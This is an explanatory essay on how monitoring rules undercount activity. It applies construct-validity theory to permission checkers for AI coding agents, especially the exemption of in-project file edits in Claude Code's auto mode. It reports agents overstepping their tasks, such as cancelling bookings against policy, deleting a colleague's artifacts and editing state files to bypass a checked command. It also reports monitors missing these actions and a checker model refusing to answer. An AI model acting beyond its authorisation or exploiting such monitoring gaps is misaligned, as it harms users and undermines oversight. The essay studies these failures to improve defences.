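# How monitoring rules with boundaries undercount activity: AI agents, permission checks and paid work

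## Monitoring rules, boundaries and construct validity

A monitoring rule is a fixed test for deciding which events to record, check or count. Every rule has a boundary, the condition that separates the events it covers from those it leaves out. A speed camera covers a stretch of road, a factory time clock covers the time between clocking in and clocking out, and another rule might cover one kind of computer command. Everything inside the boundary is the monitored region. A small region is a problem only when someone reports the count from inside it as a figure for the whole activity. The total then omits whatever happened outside the region, and readers can't tell this from the number alone.

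Employers, workers and courts have fought for decades over what to count, mostly over which minutes of a shift are work. Developers of AI agents have met the same problem more recently. An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for other programs, called tools, to carry out. Each such action is a tool call, such as running an operating system command, editing a file or changing a customer's booking. An agent on a long task makes more of these calls than most people want to approve one at a time, so users and companies rely on rules for much of the monitoring.

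*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse. It makes the tool call anyway, the database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely. The episode is one of 2,160 that Im ran on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, and scored by several rules. It failed under a rule that compared the final state of the database with the correct one, but passed under a rule that used a second language model, the "judge", to assess the transcript.

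### Three ways to miss an event

A monitoring rule can miss an unwanted event because it never checks the event, checks it but misclassifies it, or defines "unwanted" incorrectly. Tests of airline agents include an example of each.

The database comparison covers only the end of an episode, so an agent that breaks the policy along the way but leaves the right final state will pass. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct. A more careful comparison of final states would not find these violations, because they lie outside its boundary.

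The judge had a different weakness. It passed 10 or 11 of the 11 episodes in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, depending on the set-up. Giving it the policy document or the complete transcript did not help, so the problem was probably in how it judged the episodes rather than in missing information. A stronger model in the same role still passed 6.

Mistaken definitions are harder to spot, since a rule can apply one without error. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. The benchmark's definition of success allowed them to pass, even though nobody had overlooked anything in those episodes.

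Each fault needs a different repair. Widening the boundary brings in events that never reached the rule, and a better checker reduces wrong verdicts. Fixing a bad definition requires people to discuss what they wanted to know. If a team buys a stronger model to fix a boundary problem, its test scores will improve, but the rule will still miss events outside the boundary.

### The arithmetic of coverage

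Monitoring of AI agents is mostly concerned with out-of-scope actions, which are actions on something the user's task did not authorise the agent to change. For example, a user who asks an agent to fix one broken program has not authorised it to delete last year's backups. To stop such actions, developers use a permission checker, a program (usually a language model) that approves or blocks the agent's tool calls in place of the user.

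Let c be the coverage, the share of all out-of-scope actions that fall inside the monitored region. Let m be the miss rate inside the region, the share of those actions that the checker approves. The checker then catches a proportion (1 − m) of the fraction c, and nothing else, which gives

overall miss rate = 1 − c(1 − m)

Multiplied out, this is (1 − c) + cm: every out-of-scope action outside the region, plus the ones inside that the checker let through.

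In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 100 out-of-scope actions. Sixty are shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), which the checker screens, and 40 are file edits, which it does not. The checker catches 45 of the commands and misses 15, so its miss rate for the commands it screens is 25%. The 40 file edits also go through, so it misses 55 of the 100 actions, an overall miss rate of 55%.

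| Coverage | Overall miss rate if the checker misses 25% inside | If it misses 5% inside | If it misses nothing inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 90% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 40% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 70% |

At 60% coverage even a perfect checker lets 40 of the 100 actions through. Halving the checker's miss rate in the example, from 25% to 12.5%, brings the overall figure down from 55% to 47.5%. Raising coverage from 60% to 80%, with the checker no better than before, brings it down to 40%. (That second sum assumes that the newly covered actions are no harder to judge than the old ones. This may well be false, since people have a reason to draw the boundary around the easy cases.)

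Coverage here is the share of out-of-scope actions that the checker screens, which can differ a lot from the share of all actions it screens. Suppose the agent took 1,000 actions and the checker screened 950. Its developer could truthfully say that it screens 95% of what the agent does. But if 40 of the 100 out-of-scope actions were among the 50 it skipped, coverage is 60%.

The checker's own records are not enough to estimate c, because they contain only events from inside the region. Estimating c takes a second method, such as a person reading a random sample of complete logs. Without one, the inside figure, m, shows only that the overall miss rate is somewhere between m and 100%.

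Caban proposes a similar multiplication for AI evaluations that run in stages. If generating the tasks loses 30% of the valid signal, simulating the users loses 20% and judging the results loses 25%, then at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic bound and could not quantify the judging stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. The coverage formula is better justified because it only counts events, but in practice c is often unknown too.

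If the developer publishes only the 25% figure, it will be correct for out-of-scope shell commands, but a reader deciding whether to leave the agent running overnight will probably take it as the rate for all out-of-scope actions, which is 55%. The original goal was to stop the agent from changing things it should not change. The published figure covers only changes made by shell command, and the developer has not told readers that it is narrower. This gap matters in practice wherever a checker does not review some kinds of action, as with certain file edits in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

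The narrow boundary may still be a sensible choice, because checks take time and money and can wrongly block authorised actions. Im found that the strongest judge, once it had the policy document, caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly. A developer could reasonably leave low-risk actions unscreened to avoid that kind of result, but this doesn't justify reporting only the figure for activity inside the boundary.

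### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the theory of this problem in the 1950s, for tests of things like anxiety that nobody can observe directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. Its chief new idea was construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl, who were both involved in that work, explained the reasoning at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

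Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and takes the test to reflect. They imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support the claim that X predicts sweaty palms. But if a tester says that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. The tester then needs other kinds of evidence, such as whether the scores correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and are unrelated to social class and career plans. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that links a construct to observable things and to other constructs a nomological network. They argue that construct validation is needed whenever testers accept no single criterion, and no defined set of test content, as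 fully adequate to define the quality in question.

Their remark about hunger comes closest to the case of a narrow rule. A theorist who studies hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours since the last feeding as equivalent to it, however accurately they are timed, because that measure omits how much energy the animal has spent. A count of blocked shell commands relates to "acting outside the task" in much the same way. It roughly rises and falls with the construct but leaves part of it out.

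An agent's log can show that it deleted a file, but whether the user authorised the deletion can depend on what the user meant, which has to be inferred. Where the limits of the task are explicit, content validity, a simpler notion that Cronbach and Meehl also discuss, is mostly enough. To establish it, the tester defines the full set of relevant items and shows that the test samples them systematically. A monitoring rule whose boundary is set by type of command does not produce such a sample.

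Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined these separate notions into one and named the ways a measure can go wrong. He wrote mainly about tests of students and employees, but extended the principles to any way of observing or documenting consistent behaviour, including the behaviour of groups and the features of situations and objects, so they also apply to a log of tool calls.

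Messick describes two major threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is "too narrow" and leaves out important parts of the construct. When an assessment is too broad, its scores also depend on something other than the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a test of subject knowledge may require so much reading that poor readers score low however well they know the subject. A permission checker that blocked harmless commands because they contained the word "delete" would have the same defect. Messick thought that every assessment has both problems to some degree.

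Low coverage and underrepresentation overlap but are not quite the same. Suppose an auditor reviews a random 60% of an agent's actions. The sample misses about 40% of the out-of-scope actions, but it doesn't favor any particular kind, so dividing the number found by 0.6 gives a fair estimate of the total. If the 60% are all the shell commands and the missing 40% are all the file edits, the same calculation is guesswork, because nobody has looked at how the agent treats files. The distinction matters less for a checker that blocks actions, because an unscreened deletion destroys the file whether the checker missed it by chance or by design.

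Messick wrote that whoever designs an assessment should analyse the job or task to specify the boundaries of the domain, then include what matters most in it rather than everything. Messick also asked for several sorts of evidence about what a score means, and wrote that anyone who leaves out some of them should justify the omission. By the same reasoning, whoever draws a boundary in a monitoring rule should explain why it is there. "File edits are easy to undo" might be a good enough explanation for some users.

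Messick had already argued that validity belongs to the meaning of scores rather than to the test. Kane (2013) built on that idea in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposing to set out as an argument the claims that somebody wants to base on the scores, and then to examine each step. More ambitious claims need more support. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the usual chain as four inferences: from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to performance in the real domain, and from there to a decision.

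In the invented example, the first inference is that the checker actually caught 45 of 60 out-of-scope commands, and the second is that it would do about as well on similar commands. Both may be sound. The argument fails when it extends the 25% miss rate to everything the agent does in the real domain, and any decision to leave the agent unsupervised on that basis has the same flaw. The same score can support one claim but not another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the checker "is valid" without saying for what.

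Kane adds that support for an interpretation does not automatically support a use, and that rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation behind it. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further, arguing that "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, which testers should treat as separate tasks with different methods. The separation is useful for monitoring rules whichever side is right about the word, because a company can record keystrokes accurately and still be wrong to base pay on them.

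Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) raise a more basic objection in *The Concept of Validity*. They think the literature has made validity far too complicated, and argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They consider networks of correlations irrelevant to validity and think research should examine how the attribute produces the score. *Primacy of theory?* traces the disagreement to philosophy of science, explaining that Borsboom and colleagues fault the older theory for allowing claims about validity that don't refer to any attribute that exists.

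The causal test clarifies what a narrow rule cannot measure. If a checker receives only shell commands, no file edit, however destructive, can change its output, and correlation elsewhere does not make up for the missing causal path. The test is somewhat blunt, though, because it sets no minimum for how much of the attribute must affect the result. A checker with 10% coverage still produces more alarms when an agent runs more out-of-scope commands, so variation of one kind does cause variation in the result. The causal test does not settle whether that checker measures out-of-scope action or only out-of-scope commands. Messick's idea of underrepresentation is more useful for that question.

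### Construct validity in the testing of AI

A number of researchers who evaluate AI systems have recently taken up this theory. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured it. One item on their checklist, to specify the scope of the phenomenon and acknowledge any aspects left out, applies to monitoring rules without change. The developer in the invented example could do this in one line: "misses 25% of out-of-scope shell commands; does not check file edits".

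A judge can be consistent without being valid. In the airline experiment, Im's judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of episodes. The disagreement shows that the two rules measure different things, but not which one is at fault, because the database comparison also has a boundary. For the forbidden changes, the human labels identify the rule at fault.

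The simplest rule in the experiment did best on those, catching all 11. It uses no model and checks only whether the task called for a change to the data and whether a change occurred. This makes it very narrow, since an agent that changes the wrong booking will pass if the task called for some change. It also needs an answer key, which a working airline would not have. Im presents the rule as a minimum that any more elaborate method should meet, which seems a fair use of it.

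Benchmark scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to what the benchmark is meant to measure, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

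Coverage can also be zero. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the list of model capabilities in the EU's AI Act. Questions about hallucination (confident false statements) made up 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while the capabilities central to a loss of human control, such as self-replication and evading oversight, had none. Counting only benchmark questions is also a boundary, because it leaves out other research. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assessed 19 research studies on properties of this sort, two of them on autonomous replication. They rated each study for construct validity, for coverage of the full capability and for how well its findings carry over to real use. None cleared the thresholds for a strong judgment that a property is present. The evidence on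 loss of control is therefore thin, but a reader who saw only the benchmark count would conclude that nobody had studied it.

### Measuring a thing and defining it

All of this assumes that what is being measured exists independently of the rule. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* describes a doctrine that conflicts with this assumption, operationalism, under which the meaning of a theoretical term is exhausted by the operations people undertake to observe it. The results of a procedure then count as measurements "simply by fiat". Under this doctrine, a narrow rule would never undercount, because if "acting outside the task" just means setting off the checker, the checker catches every case by definition.

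The psychologist Donald Campbell rejected the view that a measurement defines what it measures. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* sets out the argument that terms refer to things researchers assume to be real, and that any single operational description is incomplete because those things may have attributes nobody knows of yet. Other operations could detect what it leaves out. Messick likewise held that a score neither equals its construct nor defines it. This is the better view for AI agents, because a deleted backup is gone whether or not a checker screened the deletion, and a second observer with access to the disk can find that out.

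Legal rules are less simple, because a statute or court that says which activities an employer must pay for partly decides what counts as work for the purposes of wages. US federal law, for example, treats some time on the employer's premises as unpaid. The hours exist independently of the rule, and anyone with a stopwatch can measure them, but their status as paid time depends on the rule. The causal test of Borsboom and colleagues hardly applies to that status, because something the rule creates cannot have existed beforehand and caused the rule's results.

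The complaint that a rule undercounts work can therefore mean two different things. It may mean that the time clock misses minutes that the law already requires the employer to pay for. This is a measurement error, and coverage and miss rates apply to it directly. The complaint may also mean that the law leaves out activities that should count as work, which an audit of the clock can't settle. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same deadlock between two users of a test of aggressiveness. One defines aggressiveness as overt assault and the other includes repressed hostility, so the evidence that persuades the second that the test is valid persuades the first that it is not. To make progress, the two sides have to argue about the definition: what the law is for, who bears the burden of the excluded time, and whether the line is clear enough for people to follow. Messick thought such questions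 belonged inside the theory of validity because the label on a construct already carries value judgments, which is true of the label "work" as well.

Whether an agent's action is out of scope also depends partly on what people decide. A user who says "you may edit anything in this folder" changes which actions are out of scope. But that decision belongs to the user, or in the airline's case to the company, so a developer who leaves file edits unchecked has not authorised them. A legislature, by contrast, can make an activity unpaid by leaving it out of paid time, within the limits of its powers.

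## Claude Code's auto mode and the file edits it does not check

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's own computer. It originally asked the user before almost every edit or command. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns that people who see so many stop paying close attention to them. Some users turned the prompts off. Others ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the agent can do but needs more configuration for each new task.

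Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a permission checker. Anthropic had logged incidents in which the agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to run migrations against a production database. It attributes all of them to overeagerness, meaning that the agent did more than the user intended while trying to help. The company tuned the checker to catch such actions and honest mistakes.

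### How auto mode decides a tool call

Each tool call goes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies settles it. Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026 gives this order:

1. Claude Code compares the call with rules that the user or the user's organisation has written. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run. If several match, deny beats ask and ask beats allow.
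2. If no rule applies, Claude Code automatically approves calls that only read, and calls that edit a file in the working directory, which is normally the folder of the project at hand.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, a separate language model that Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. If the checker blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

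The first two steps have exceptions. In the first, auto mode suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule approving every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the checker. Narrower rules, such as one that approves a project's test command, stay in force. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through unchecked. In the second step, the exception covers a list of protected paths, including Git's internal folder, the shell's start-up files and most of Claude Code's own settings. Edits to those generally go to the checker even when the user has written a rule allowing them.

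The checker works in two stages. The first answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

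In the original design, the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the checker into approving something. It removed the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Anthropic accepts that this leaves the checker without some useful information. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

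### Why edits inside the project are exempt

Anthropic says auto mode doesn't check file edits inside a project because agents edit source files constantly, and waiting for the checker each time would slow down routine coding. It also says these edits are "reviewable via version control". A system such as Git keeps earlier versions, so a developer can inspect what changed and undo it.

Both are good reasons when the files are source code. Version control protects other files in the folder less well, because Git can restore only what someone has committed, and many projects configure it to ignore data, logs and build output. The review also happens after the edit, which is too late if another program has already acted on the changed file.

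A better argument for concentrating on shell commands is that their text reveals less about what they will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a command that cleans and rebuilds a project by following instructions stored in a project file. The same command deletes some build output in one workspace but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another. A file edit, by contrast, states its change in the call. Wu and colleagues therefore built their approval system for shell commands only, though they acknowledge that an edit can do harm by itself, for example by overwriting a configuration file. If edits are easy to judge, checking them should work well, so the argument supports starting with commands more than it supports leaving edits unchecked permanently.

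The exemption matters less for harmful code than for harmful changes to data. When the agent runs a script it has written, it uses a shell command, and Anthropic instructs the checker to evaluate what the script does. But if an edit does damage as soon as it is made, there is no later command for the checker to stop.

### A test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts asking for four kinds of routine operations work: cleaning up repository branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out artifacts (files that builds or experiments leave behind). The user's aim is always clear, but the prompts deliberately leave open exactly which things the agent may touch, how widely it may act or how risky the work is. According to *Can Claude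 Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary by the AI news outlet Machine Heart, each task comes in 32 versions that combine four levels of specificity, four sizes of target and two levels of risk.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labelled each action as authorised or out of scope, with human verification. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits inside the project, which never reached the checker. The checker reviewed the other 160 actions and missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones.

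These percentages are enough to infer the coverage, c, from the formula for the overall miss rate:

0.810 = 1 − c(1 − 0.703)

c = 0.190 / 0.297 ≈ 0.64

So about 64% of the out-of-scope actions fell inside the monitored region. The raw counts in Machine Heart's summary allow a check on this. Auto mode blocked 27 out-of-scope actions and missed 115, which makes 142 altogether. It also blocked 22 authorised actions, and all of these must be among the 160 it reviewed, because it can't block an edit that it never checks. Ji and colleagues put the false-block rate for reviewed actions at 31.9%, which implies 69 authorised actions (22 / 0.319) and leaves 91 out-of-scope ones. Dividing 91 by 142 gives 64% again. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

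| | Out of scope, blocked | Out of scope, approved | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by the checker | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 160 |
| File edits inside the project | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 93 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 253 |

Machine Heart describes all 93 edits as misses, which can't be right, since 42 of them were authorised.

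Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that the checker never saw, and the other 64 were actions it reviewed and allowed. If Anthropic had sent the edits to the checker, and it had caught the same share of them as it did of the other out-of-scope actions, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to about 70%. A perfect checker with the existing boundary would still have missed 36%. Both problems are serious, but the checker's errors caused more of the misses on this benchmark. It blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block was practically no evidence that the agent had gone outside its task.

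Machine Heart's breakdown suggests that the checker responded to how alarming an action looked. Deleting one wrong object looks harmless, even when the user never authorised it, and the overall miss rate was 94.4% for prompts with the smallest targets, compared with 77.6% for those with the broadest. The false-block rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones.

The unchecked edits were about as likely to be out of scope as the checked actions (55% against 57%). Anthropic's post describes the checked actions as the only ones "with real downside potential", which looks wrong for this kind of work.

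### How a file edit can replace a command

Ji and colleagues found that the unchecked edits had the most pronounced effect in artifact cleanup, where the miss rate was 92.9%. The agent would normally delete artifacts with a command-line tool, and the checker would review that command. When the tool was unavailable, the agent tended to instead edit the state files, where the system records what exists.

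Suppose a project keeps a list of its stored artifacts in a text file. A user asks the agent to delete the old artifacts for a certain ticket, but the deletion tool is missing, so the agent opens the list, removes the entries that seem to match and saves the file. If some of those entries belonged to a colleague, they are gone just as if the agent had run the deletion command. But auto mode approves the change without consulting the checker, because it is an edit inside the working directory.

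This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade anything. Auto mode tells an agent not to work around a block, but here a program was missing and nothing had been blocked. Users usually want an agent to find another way to finish the job in that situation. A rule whose boundary depends on the type of tool will tend to miss activity in this way whenever two tools can produce the same result.

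It is harder to say how often this gap matters outside the benchmark. Many companies keep their artifacts and jobs on a server, where a local edit has no effect until the agent pushes or deploys it, and that normally requires a command the checker reviews. The gap matters most when the file that needs protecting is in the project folder, or when a running program reads files from that folder directly.

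### Why 17% and 81% do not conflict

Ji and colleagues write that their result reflects "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction" of Anthropic's 17%. They loosely describe Anthropic's sample as production traffic. The 0.4% false-block rate does come from 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but the 17% comes from the 52 overeager actions. Anthropic picked these from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so someone had already objected to each one. In AmPermBench, the permitted and forbidden targets are next to each other, and an out-of-scope action can look almost identical to an authorised one.

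The two studies also define a miss differently. Anthropic counted dangerous actions that got through, while Ji and colleagues counted any out-of-scope change, even in low-risk development settings. Their count can therefore include changes that most people wouldn't call dangerous.

The boundary accounts for only a small part of the difference. Anthropic presents the 17% as the checker's own performance, so it should be compared with 70.3%, not 81.0%. Anthropic's post doesn't estimate how many overeager actions were project edits, which it would need to calculate an overall miss rate for its employees' sessions. With a sample of only 52, a rough 95% interval around 17% runs from 9% to 30%. Even 30% is far below 70.3%, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and most of the gap probably comes from differences in the workload and the definition.

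Anthropic's account of the checker's misses fits this reading. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had said "clean up the PR", referring to a proposed code change, and the checker accepted this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history. AmPermBench is full of requests that are vague in this way, so one would expect a much higher miss rate on it. Which rate better fits a particular developer depends a good deal on how precisely they write instructions.

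### Auto mode compared with manual review

Anthropic wrote that a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully review every action. The argument for auto mode is largely that few people review that carefully.

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were by then approving 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve. To find out what users would miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester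 had approved, and in six it allowed one that the tester had refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people click through prompts, but it comes from testers in a purpose-built environment. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and may check more carefully. The planted items were also all obviously dangerous commands, so the 89% catch rate doesn't measure how auto mode would handle file edits or the more ordinary-looking actions in AmPermBench.

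Manual review covers more actions than auto mode because people are also asked to approve edits. If people catch 13.6% of all dangerous actions, edits included, and the checker catches 89% of the ones it reviews, then auto mode catches more as long as it reviews more than about 15% of them (0.136 / 0.89). At the 64% coverage inferred from AmPermBench, it would catch 57%, roughly four times as many as people would. This calculation combines rates from different populations, so it does not estimate performance in real use, but the gap is wide enough that the exemption for edits is not, by itself, a good reason to return to manual review.

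Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database is an example of severity 7. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

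Those percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. The share of all auto mode sessions that cause serious harm is probably much lower than 2.4%. The comparison could also mislead if the pipeline flags the two kinds of session differently. For instance, if it flagged more harmless auto mode sessions, the 2.4% would fall without anyone being safer. Users also choose their mode, perhaps according to the work they are doing. Unlike the study with testers, grading whole sessions can pick up harm done through file edits, but the study is still better evidence because it gave both reviewers the same commands.

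Two outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the checker. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real traffic. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent by putting malicious instructions in material it would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models with the permission checks off, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than the checker.

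### What "each tool call" leaves out

Auto mode's classifier does not check file edits in the working directory, but two Anthropic posts, taken literally, say that it checks every tool call. The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says "Before each tool call runs, a classifier reviews it", and the August announcement says auto mode "routes each tool call through a classifier". The engineering post describes the exemption, and Ji and colleagues had measured its effect four months before the August announcement. That announcement mentions that the user's own permission rules come before the classifier, but not the exemption for these edits.

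The technical documentation is accurate. In November 2026 it listed automatic edit approval as a separate step and stated that reads and working-directory edits outside protected paths "skip the classifier". Wu and colleagues described the same design in October, in which reads and edits inside the project proceed and shell commands go to the checker. Anthropic's general page on permissions says that a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, then refers readers to the list of actions it checks.

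"Each tool call" is probably shorthand for a general audience, but it appears in the same announcement as the 89% figure. A reader who puts the two together will conclude that auto mode stops 89% of dangerous actions of every kind. However, the study tested only commands, and a class of file edits never reaches the checker.

The exemption was still in place in late November 2026, and it now affects many more people because, from version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Scripted runs start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Anthropic has since moved the checker to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and in many sessions the review now runs on Anthropic's servers, but it still covers only the calls that the decision order sends to the checker. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AmPermBench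 on a newer version in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, and the checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that reached it. This figure also leaves out actions that were never sent to the checker.

Users can move the boundary to some extent. One setting sends almost all shell commands to the checker, including those that a narrow allow rule would have approved, and Anthropic describes it as trading "latency for coverage". The setting doesn't affect file edits. For those, users can write an ask rule, which brings back the prompt for the edits it covers, or a deny rule, which blocks them. Both take effect before the automatic approval. But an ask rule returns the decision to a person, and Anthropic's own study suggests that people usually click yes.

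## Permission checkers when the user has not stated the limits of the task

Yang and colleagues give an example from AmPermBench, the set of vague operations requests on which Claude Code's auto mode let through most out-of-scope actions. A user asks a coding agent to delete the stale experiment artifacts for a range of tickets, without saying whose. Some of the matching artifacts belong to a colleague. The agent proposes deleting those too, and the permission checker approves. AmPermBench counts the approval as a miss because its answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own artifacts.

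The checker reviewed this deletion, so sending it more kinds of action would not have helped. Whether it made a mistake depends on what the task was. The agent did as it was told if the task was to delete the stale artifacts, but went too far if the task was to delete only the user's own. Only the answer key contained that restriction. When Yang and colleagues added it to the request and submitted the same deletion again, the checker blocked it.

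### Three checkers and the original requests

Yang and colleagues ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, all of which can hand approval decisions to a language model. They recorded every action that reached each checker and the checker's decision. They counted an action as out of scope if it named any object that the answer key did not allow.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Miss rate | Authorised actions blocked | False-block rate |
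| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 54% | 19 of 52 | 37% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 93% | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 80% | 15 of 49 | 31% |

These rates are a poor way to rank the products, since each checker judged only its own agent's actions, but they are more useful for judging whether a checker could tell the two kinds of action apart. A checker that ignored scope and blocked 30% of all actions at random would miss 70% of the out-of-scope actions and block 30% of the authorised ones, so the two rates would add up to 100%. In the table they add up to 91%, 103% and 111%. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often each checker blocked the two kinds. There were too few actions to rule out a weak ability to distinguish them, but a strong one would have been detected.

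Most out-of-scope proposals came when the agent had to work out the targets itself. When the request named its target, the share of runs that led to an out-of-scope proposal was 0% for Claude Code and Codex and 3% for Qwen Code. It rose to 31% for Claude Code, 75% for Codex and 31% for Qwen Code when the request gave a range of tickets and left out the word "my".

Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each out-of-scope action broke. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The missing rules concerned who owned an object, which software component it belonged to, and which environment it was in (development, for example).

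### Stronger models and more context

A stronger model can't apply a rule it has no way of knowing. When Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests, unchanged, to a stronger model from each product's vendor, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35.

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 when its checker used the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. But the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions from prompt injection tests, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

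They also gave nine models the same checking procedure, rebuilt from an open-source checker, and had them judge all 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 authorised ones. Under the original requests, the models missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. The set-up that best separated the two kinds of action missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

Extra information about the targets did not help the models catch more out-of-scope actions overall. The pooled miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% when the models could also read tool outputs, and 59% when they could see each object's current owner and status as well. Learning that an artifact belongs to a colleague gives a checker no reason to block its deletion unless the task was limited to the user's own artifacts. The information did help models recognise harmless actions, and the false-block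 rate fell from 25% to 16%. With both kinds of information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

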